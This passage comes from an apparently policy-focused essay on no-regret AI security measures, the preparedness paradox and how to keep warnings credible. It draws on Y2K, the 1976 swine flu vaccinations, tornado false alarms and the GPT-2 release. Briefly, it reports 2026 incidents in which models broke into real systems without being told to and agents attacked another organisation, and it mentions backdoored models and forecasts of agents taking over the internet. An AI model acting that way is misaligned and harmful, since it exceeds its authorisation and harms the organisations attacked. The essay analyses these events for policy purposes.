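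An air-gapped SL5 site, which has no outside network connection, protects against more threats than the classifier but is much harder to undo. Parts of it can still be reused. Devpolicy Blog's *Getting real about adaptation to climate change* describes a town that buys the land for a dike and builds only once the sea has clearly risen. If the town never needs the dike, it can sell the land. The owner of an SL5 site could probably also sell the land, with its planning permission and large electricity connection, but could not sell the shielding or guard posts.

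IFP suggests the pilot sites could earn income by running sensitive work for the government, whether or not a frontier model ever needed them. Anthropic sees its limits on outbound data as preparation for moving weights to isolated networks if that becomes necessary, so some of the learning can begin without a new building.

An ordinary data centre can also be designed for a later upgrade. Hallegatte and colleagues report that Copenhagen's water managers plan drains for 70 percent more runoff than the city has now, because a bigger drain costs little extra at the design stage and a great deal after construction. A developer could similarly allow for stronger floors, wider gaps between rooms and a second entrance. This works only for changes that add little cost at the design stage, and nobody has published an estimate of how much of an SL5 site those changes would cover.

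### What the label can hide

In *Climate Adaptation Heuristics and the Science/Policy Divide*, Preston, Mustelin and Maloney examined 108 publications whose wording suggested a no-regrets approach. Of these, 71 endorsed it and only three criticised it. Preston and colleagues think true no-regret options are hard to find, because calling a measure no-regret means assuming that whatever people give up for it is acceptable and that everyone affected agrees.

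Opportunity cost is a serious problem for security teams, whose scarcest resource is experienced people. Suppose a team has twelve engineer-months available, which cost $2.4 million. One project would prevent $3 million of ordinary losses, so it is no-regret. Another would take the same months and have a 10 percent chance of averting $100 million of harm, for an expected benefit of $10 million. Choosing the first because it is no-regret gives up $7 million of expected benefit. If the chance of averting the larger harm were below 3 percent, the first project would be better. The team therefore still has to estimate probabilities when a no-regret project competes with another for the same people.

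The objection also applies to exotic safeguards, if Karnofsky is right that protecting the weights took effort away from routine maintenance at Anthropic. A security manager should compare projects by expected benefit per engineer-month and use the test to see which of those estimates depend on a guess. Projects that need different staff compete much less with each other, since laboratory staff who test sewage could not have been securing a data centre.

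No-regret measures may also be too weak for the worst cases. Good logs and fast patching would not stop a major state's top-priority operation, and disease surveillance detects an epidemic only after it has begun. Preston and colleagues add that an easy first step can reduce the demand for further ones. Their worry fits the American position of 1992, which favoured no-regret programmes instead of binding targets. The remedy is to approve the easy measure together with a date for deciding on the next, harder one.

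### Whether firms would buy them anyway

Companies sometimes fail to adopt measures that would pay for themselves, so there is little evidence that a law requiring such measures would add only paperwork. In 2017 attackers stole data on about 147 million people from Equifax, an American credit bureau, through a flaw whose fix had been free and public for about two months. Equifax had strong reason to install the fix because its whole business was personal data. It agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle the resulting claims.

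AI companies have left similar gaps, such as Anthropic's surplus accounts and OpenAI's thin monitoring of its research agents, and hurried to close them only after the break-ins of 2026. In *Designing Climate Change Adaptation Policies*, Hallegatte, Lecocq and de Perthuis (2011) describe the same pattern in governments, which find it easier to act after a crisis even though prevention is often much cheaper. They note that a warning system would probably have saved many lives in the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, but that governments set one up only afterwards.

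Some of a company's under-investment in safeguards is rational. IFP's example is a foreign state that hides a backdoor in a model for use in a future war. The backdoor doesn't reduce the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little reason to pay for a thorough search. Only a rule, a subsidy or an agreement among competitors will produce enough of these safeguards.

When most firms would buy a safeguard anyway, requiring it costs careful firms very little and also covers the others. The rule's wording matters, because a company can satisfy a requirement for an incident plan with a document that nobody reads. A requirement to run an unannounced exercise twice a year and report how long the staff took to stop a test agent would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. Regulators could also ask what share of critical flaws a company repairs within thirty days, a figure that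 a well-run security team already has.

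## The preparedness paradox and the credibility of warnings

The preparedness paradox is that when preparation prevents harm, the absence of harm makes the preparation look unnecessary. If a safeguard against a dangerous AI capability works, people may decide that the developer wasted its money. A firm that patches its software quickly can compare its losses with those of slower rivals, but a safeguard against a single dangerous capability rarely allows such a comparison. The paradox also gives an excuse to anyone whose prediction of harm fails, because they can always claim that the preparation worked.

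### Three explanations for a quiet outcome

When nothing bad follows a warning, preparation may have stopped a real threat, the threat may never have existed, or it may be real but not yet here. Each explanation predicts different evidence.

| What happened | Places that did not prepare | Faults found while preparing | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation stopped a real threat | Clearly more harm | Serious ones | Harm returns if preparation lapses |
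| The threat never existed | No more harm | Mostly trivial | Still quiet |
| The threat is real but late | No more harm yet | Serious ones that nobody has exploited | Harm arrives |

Suppose an official thought beforehand that the threat was real with probability π, and that a real threat would still leave things quiet with probability q. After a quiet outcome, the official should believe in the threat with probability

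πq / (πq + 1 − π).

In this example, π, the initial belief that the threat is real, is 50 percent, and q is the chance of a quiet year if it is real. In a country whose preparations would stop a real threat nine times in ten, q is 0.9 and the belief falls only to 47 percent. A quiet year in a neighbouring country that did nothing is much more informative. If that country had only one chance in ten of escaping a real threat, q is 0.1 and the belief falls to 9 percent. But if the threat had only an even chance of arriving that year, q rises to 0.55 and the belief falls only to 35 percent.

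### The Year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved scarce memory by storing only the last two digits of a year, so many computers could not tell 2000 from 1900. Governments and companies feared that payrolls, power stations and air traffic control would fail on 1 January 2000, and they spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion worldwide on repairs. The United States spent around $100 billion, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Hundreds of computer problems followed, but none caused serious disruption.

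The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a coordinating body set up under the United Nations, compared Y2K spending in 50 countries, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each. The index ran from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, yet the center saw no significant difference in outcomes between countries that started early and those that started late. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, notes that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and that the country repaired only critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy around the new year, but very little broke there.

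Quiggin, an Australian economist who had doubted the danger in print before 2000, concludes that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. Defenders of the effort reply that late starters borrowed tools and knowledge from the early ones. The cost of repairing a line of code fell from $1 or $2 in 1996 to a few cents. The Senate committee says that multinational companies also repaired their foreign sites, and that many organisations had extra staff ready to run systems by hand. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that developing countries depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed.

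Quiggin accepts that last argument for very poor countries but not for Italy. He makes a stronger comparison within the United States, where millions of small businesses had done little to prepare. They reported few failures in January, and surveys had found that over 70 percent of companies had Y2K faults before the date and fixed them without the public noticing. He argues that repairing most systems when they failed would have been enough.

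The faults found during preparation give a more mixed picture. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes how Chrysler set the clocks at one plant forward to 31 December 1999. The security system locked everyone in or out, and the time clocks that fed the payroll stopped working. Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About a tenth used dates, and 4 percent of those, or roughly three controllers, had a fault, though Kraft treated every one as critical. Thomas had led Deloitte's international Y2K work, so he too had a reputation at stake.

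In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson put Cambridge University's total spending on the problem at under £200,000, against a turnover of £300 million. None of the faults his study found would have seriously affected operations if the university had ignored them until January 2000.

One missed fault caused harm. Software that served nine English hospitals miscalculated mothers' ages when screening for Down's syndrome. In a Guardian article reprinted by the Gulf Times, Thomas writes that more than 150 women received wrong results. According to The Independent, the error lasted from 4 January to 24 May 2000, and a routine audit found it.

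Y2K preparation probably prevented serious trouble in large systems that depended on dates, but the fear about ordinary chips was close to a false alarm. In late 1998 experts expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips to fail, but tests a year later cut the forecast to 0.001 percent. How much money was wasted is still uncertain. Barton, in the New Zealand Herald, reported that the research firm IDC blamed hype for $70 billion of needless cost, about a fifth of IDC's worldwide total. Quiggin put the share far higher, at "most" of the spending. Australia's only official account of its programme, which cost an estimated A$12 billion, was a 17-page report that did not compare costs and benefits.

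Some of this evidence was available before 2000. One consultancy expected 35 percent of failures to occur during 1999, but nobody reported a critical one that year. Spending continued partly because a manager who skipped repairs and suffered a breakdown could expect a lawsuit, while one who overspent could credit the repairs for the lack of failures. Doubters also struggled to get attention. Anderson's university sent his reassuring findings to more than 400 organisations two weeks before the new year and got four radio interviews.

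### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In early 1976 about 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a swine influenza virus. Krause recalls in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* that the illness was mostly mild, with one or two deaths, but that officials took the virus for a descendant of the one behind the 1918 pandemic. In March President Ford announced that the government would try to vaccinate the whole population. More than 40 million people received the vaccine between October and December.

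The epidemic never came, and this time vaccination can't have prevented it. Kilbourne reports in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* that nobody found a case outside Fort Dix in the following months, and vaccination began more than half a year after the outbreak.

Instead, the preparation did harm. Doctors noticed more cases than usual of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often causes paralysis and sometimes kills. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* reports that vaccination multiplied the risk by about 7.6, or ten extra cases per million people. That is roughly 430 extra cases among 43 million people. The government stopped the programme in December.

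Sencer and Millar, in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, argue that protection against swine flu would have far outweighed this small risk if the virus had been spreading. Sencer ran the federal Center for Disease Control at the time and had pressed for the programme. Their argument is sound for a virus that is spreading, but by October the government had seen no sign of spread for months and vaccinated people anyway.

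The incoming health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked two Harvard scholars, Neustadt and Fineberg, to find out what had gone wrong. Their report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), criticised officials for deciding more than they had to at the start. The government had to order the vaccine early because making it takes months, but it could have decided later than March whether to inject everyone in the autumn. Kilbourne, who advised Ford, still defended immediate vaccination over stockpiling. The disagreement is about lead time, because a stockpile is useful only if doctors can give the injections faster than the virus spreads.

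Neustadt and Fineberg also criticised officials for hiding their uncertainty. Experts told the president that an epidemic was possible and let him draw his own conclusion. When later asked for the probability, they gave estimates from about 2 to 20 percent. A winter without an epidemic could not show which of them was right, because its probability was 98 percent on the lowest estimate and still 80 percent on the highest. The public, which had heard no estimate, saw only that the government had been wrong. Health authorities lost credibility as the programme went on.

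### Whether false alarms make people ignore the next warning

The best field evidence on Karnofsky's worry about crying wolf comes from American tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates, controlling for factors such as a tornado's strength. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more. However, they inferred behaviour from casualties and could not observe who had taken shelter.

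Surveys of self-reported behaviour disagree about whether false alarms make people less likely to protect themselves. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed about 800 people and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and found no such link, and respondents who believed that false alarms were common said they were more likely to take shelter. The two surveys covered different places, and people may overstate how careful they are, which would hide a real effect.

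In both surveys, people's beliefs about the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate in their county. That makes it harder to explain how false alarms could change behaviour, unless people respond to warnings out of habit, without keeping count of the false ones.

Evidence from hurricanes is more reassuring. In *Crying Wolf*, Dow and Cutter (1998) questioned coastal residents of the Carolinas about Hurricane Fran, which came about two months after they had faced evacuation orders for Hurricane Bertha. The earlier false alarm had little influence on whether they evacuated for Fran.

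*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with a heavy penalty if they did not and the roads froze. Participants were less likely to follow the advice they received when it produced many false alarms, but a modest cut in false alarms made no significant difference. Telling them the probability of freezing made them more willing to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

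Together, the studies suggest that one false alarm does limited damage to the credibility of warnings and a long run of them does more. The comparison with AI is loose. Responding to a tornado warning takes half an hour in a basement, while responding to a warning about a dangerous model may cost a country billions of dollars. Tornado warnings also come from government forecasters with no commercial interest, which may not be true of warnings about AI.

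### When the threat arrives late

In France, a real threat came after people had stopped believing in it. In 2009 the government ordered 94 million doses of vaccine against a new swine flu and used fewer than 6 million. The pandemic was milder than officials had feared, and the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, faced ridicule. The state then let its stock of protective masks shrink from well over a billion to little more than 100 million by the time COVID-19 arrived in 2020.

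The ridicule was only one cause. Masks also expire, and a policy change had shifted some of the responsibility for buying them to employers. But after 2009, nobody in office had much reason to argue for an expensive stockpile.

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American election results with federal disaster spending by county and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief money after a disaster but not for money spent on preparing. They estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of future damage. The government spends much less on preparation than on relief, so a small reward for it would be hard to detect. Even so, the results give politicians little electoral reason to fund a safeguard whose benefits would come after the next election and go unnoticed.

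### GPT-2 and the charge of hype

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company published a much smaller version and withheld the full one, worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Newspapers turned this into a story about a model too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model, spreading fear and obstructing other scientists' attempts to check its work.

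OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement. By then two graduate students at Brown University had built a similar model for about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI had monitored for misuse and reported no strong evidence of it. Cornell researchers had asked readers to rate the credibility of articles the models wrote. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the version released in August scored 6.72, so releasing the full model added little danger.

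The full release of GPT-2 made it possible to see what happened without the restriction, and no flood of fake news followed. OpenAI's warning was close to a false alarm about GPT-2 itself, but it was an early warning about language models in general. By May 2024, the harm that OpenAI feared in 2019 had begun to appear on a modest scale. That month OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its much stronger models, though none seemed to have reached a larger audience because of them.

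OpenAI handled the release better than its reputation suggests. It described the staged release as an experiment, promised to discuss the strategy publicly within six months, and lifted the restriction once it had evidence. But its warning included no probability, and "too dangerous" was easier to remember than the follow-up. The best defence of the decision is that the delay had few downsides.

Later critics also accused those issuing warnings of self-interest. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's main AI laboratory, told an Australian newspaper that large companies were promoting fear of extinction to win rules that would burden open-source competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to pursue "regulatory capture". When Anthropic reported the Chinese espionage campaign the following month, Yann LeCun, then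 at Meta, told an American senator that he was being manipulated by people who wanted to regulate open-source models out of existence.

The accusation that AI companies exaggerate dangers is partly plausible, because safety rules tend to favour large firms. But a motive to exaggerate does not make a warning false, and the companies also have commercial reasons to play dangers down. Outsiders can judge a warning better by asking which evidence reached the public through someone other than the company.

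### What the incidents of 2026 changed

By that standard, the incidents of 2026 were stronger evidence than anything before them. Public knowledge of the 2025 espionage campaign came mostly from Anthropic's own account, while much of the evidence in 2026 came from outside investigators and the victims (Hugging Face and the Australian government).

Australia changed its policy on reporting such break-ins, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive still dismissed warnings about the danger to humanity.

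Both reactions can be consistent with the evidence. The incidents showed that current models can break into real systems without being told to, but not whether a model could end civilisation or help a novice make a virus. They also did not remove suspicion about the motives of the companies issuing warnings. When a company lets its agents attack another organisation and then asks for new laws, its warning is more credible, but there is less reason to trust its judgement.

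In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37 percent in 2021. That figure measures unease about AI in daily life, so it is weak evidence of whether people believe a particular laboratory.

### Stating probabilities and what would prove them wrong

A warning that states a probability loses less credibility if the event does not happen. Suppose a developer names five dangerous capabilities and gives each a 20 percent chance of arriving within a year. If the chances are independent, none will arrive in about a third of such years, and the developer can point out in advance that this would be unremarkable. With ten such forecasts, the chance that none comes true is 11 percent if the 20 percent estimate is right and 82 percent if the true probability is 2 percent. Outsiders therefore need many forecasts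 before they can begin to tell a careful forecaster from an alarmist.

The advantage of giving numbers has limits. People tend to remember that a company warned of something and forget the number, and nobody can check a probability for a single catastrophe. Numbers work best for nearer events that outsiders can see, such as the month in which a model will finish a particular simulated attack. AISI's forecast for its hardest network underestimated the models. Publishing underestimates as well as overestimates helps to answer the charge that forecasters always exaggerate.

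A developer can also say beforehand what would change its mind. During planning for the 1976 swine flu vaccination program, Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the advisory committee, asked what evidence should lead the government to stockpile the vaccine instead of injecting it. Neustadt and Fineberg thought officials should have answered him. Officials could have said, for example, that the government would stockpile the vaccine if no second outbreak appeared by September.

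A developer could promise to relax its biology classifier if, by a fixed date, a trial large enough to detect a doubling of novices' odds of success found no meaningful improvement with the current model. For cyberattacks, it could use open-weight models to see what happens without its safeguards, once those models had caught up with the restricted one. If such a model circulated for two years and investigators found no serious attack that depended on it, the original warning was probably too strong. This test is weaker for rare disasters, because two years without one are likely even if the danger is real. Creating the comparison on purpose would also be unethical.

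Amodei's September forecast, that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, shows why warnings can be hard to test. The date is useful, but "might" is compatible with any outcome, so the forecast would not be refuted if nothing had happened by September 2027. He could have named a test that models should pass by then if he was right.

### Lifting measures, and letting outsiders check

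Anthropic kept open the option of lifting its ASL-3 protections. A company that visibly relaxes a measure when the danger turns out to be smaller than expected gives people a reason to believe its next warning. Y2K offices that had planned to run for years closed within months, but their final reports mostly congratulated the people who had done the work.

Anthropic's option meant little in practice, because it had no date and depended on a conclusion that the company could not reach. Executives also face uneven blame, as Y2K managers did. One who lifts a safeguard too early may be blamed for a disaster, while one who keeps it too long draws complaints from some biologists. It would help to set a review date on which the company must publish its reasons for keeping, narrowing or ending the safeguard. Otherwise, a company that drops a safeguard to keep up with a rival could claim to be following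 the evidence.

Independent review can correct for both kinds of bias. Quiggin proposes giving someone the official job of arguing against the consensus, as the Catholic Church did with its "devil's advocate", who collected evidence against candidates for sainthood. Pope John Paul II abolished the office in 1983 and then created more saints than all his predecessors since the sixteenth century combined. Quiggin doubts that such a sceptic would have prevented the overspending on Y2K, but thinks one might have reduced it and moved more of the money into general disaster preparation.

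AI companies have begun to give outsiders access, with mixed results. Mowshowitz values the risk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish because they often contain facts that embarrass the company. Such admissions are more believable than warnings that might help sell a product. He wants independent audits of these reports, but asks who would choose the auditors and doubts that any rule could stop a determined company from gaming the audits. He also thinks the companies have not given their embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

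An auditor who checks only whether a company has been careful enough will never report that it has been too careful, so reviewers need to look for both. They could record what each safeguard cost, how many serious attempts at misuse it blocked and how many honest users it turned away. A law that creates an obligation could also set the date and budget of this review, before anyone knows whose reputation the result will hurt. Califano commissioned his study of the swine flu programme within weeks of taking office, which was easier for him because he had not made the original decision.
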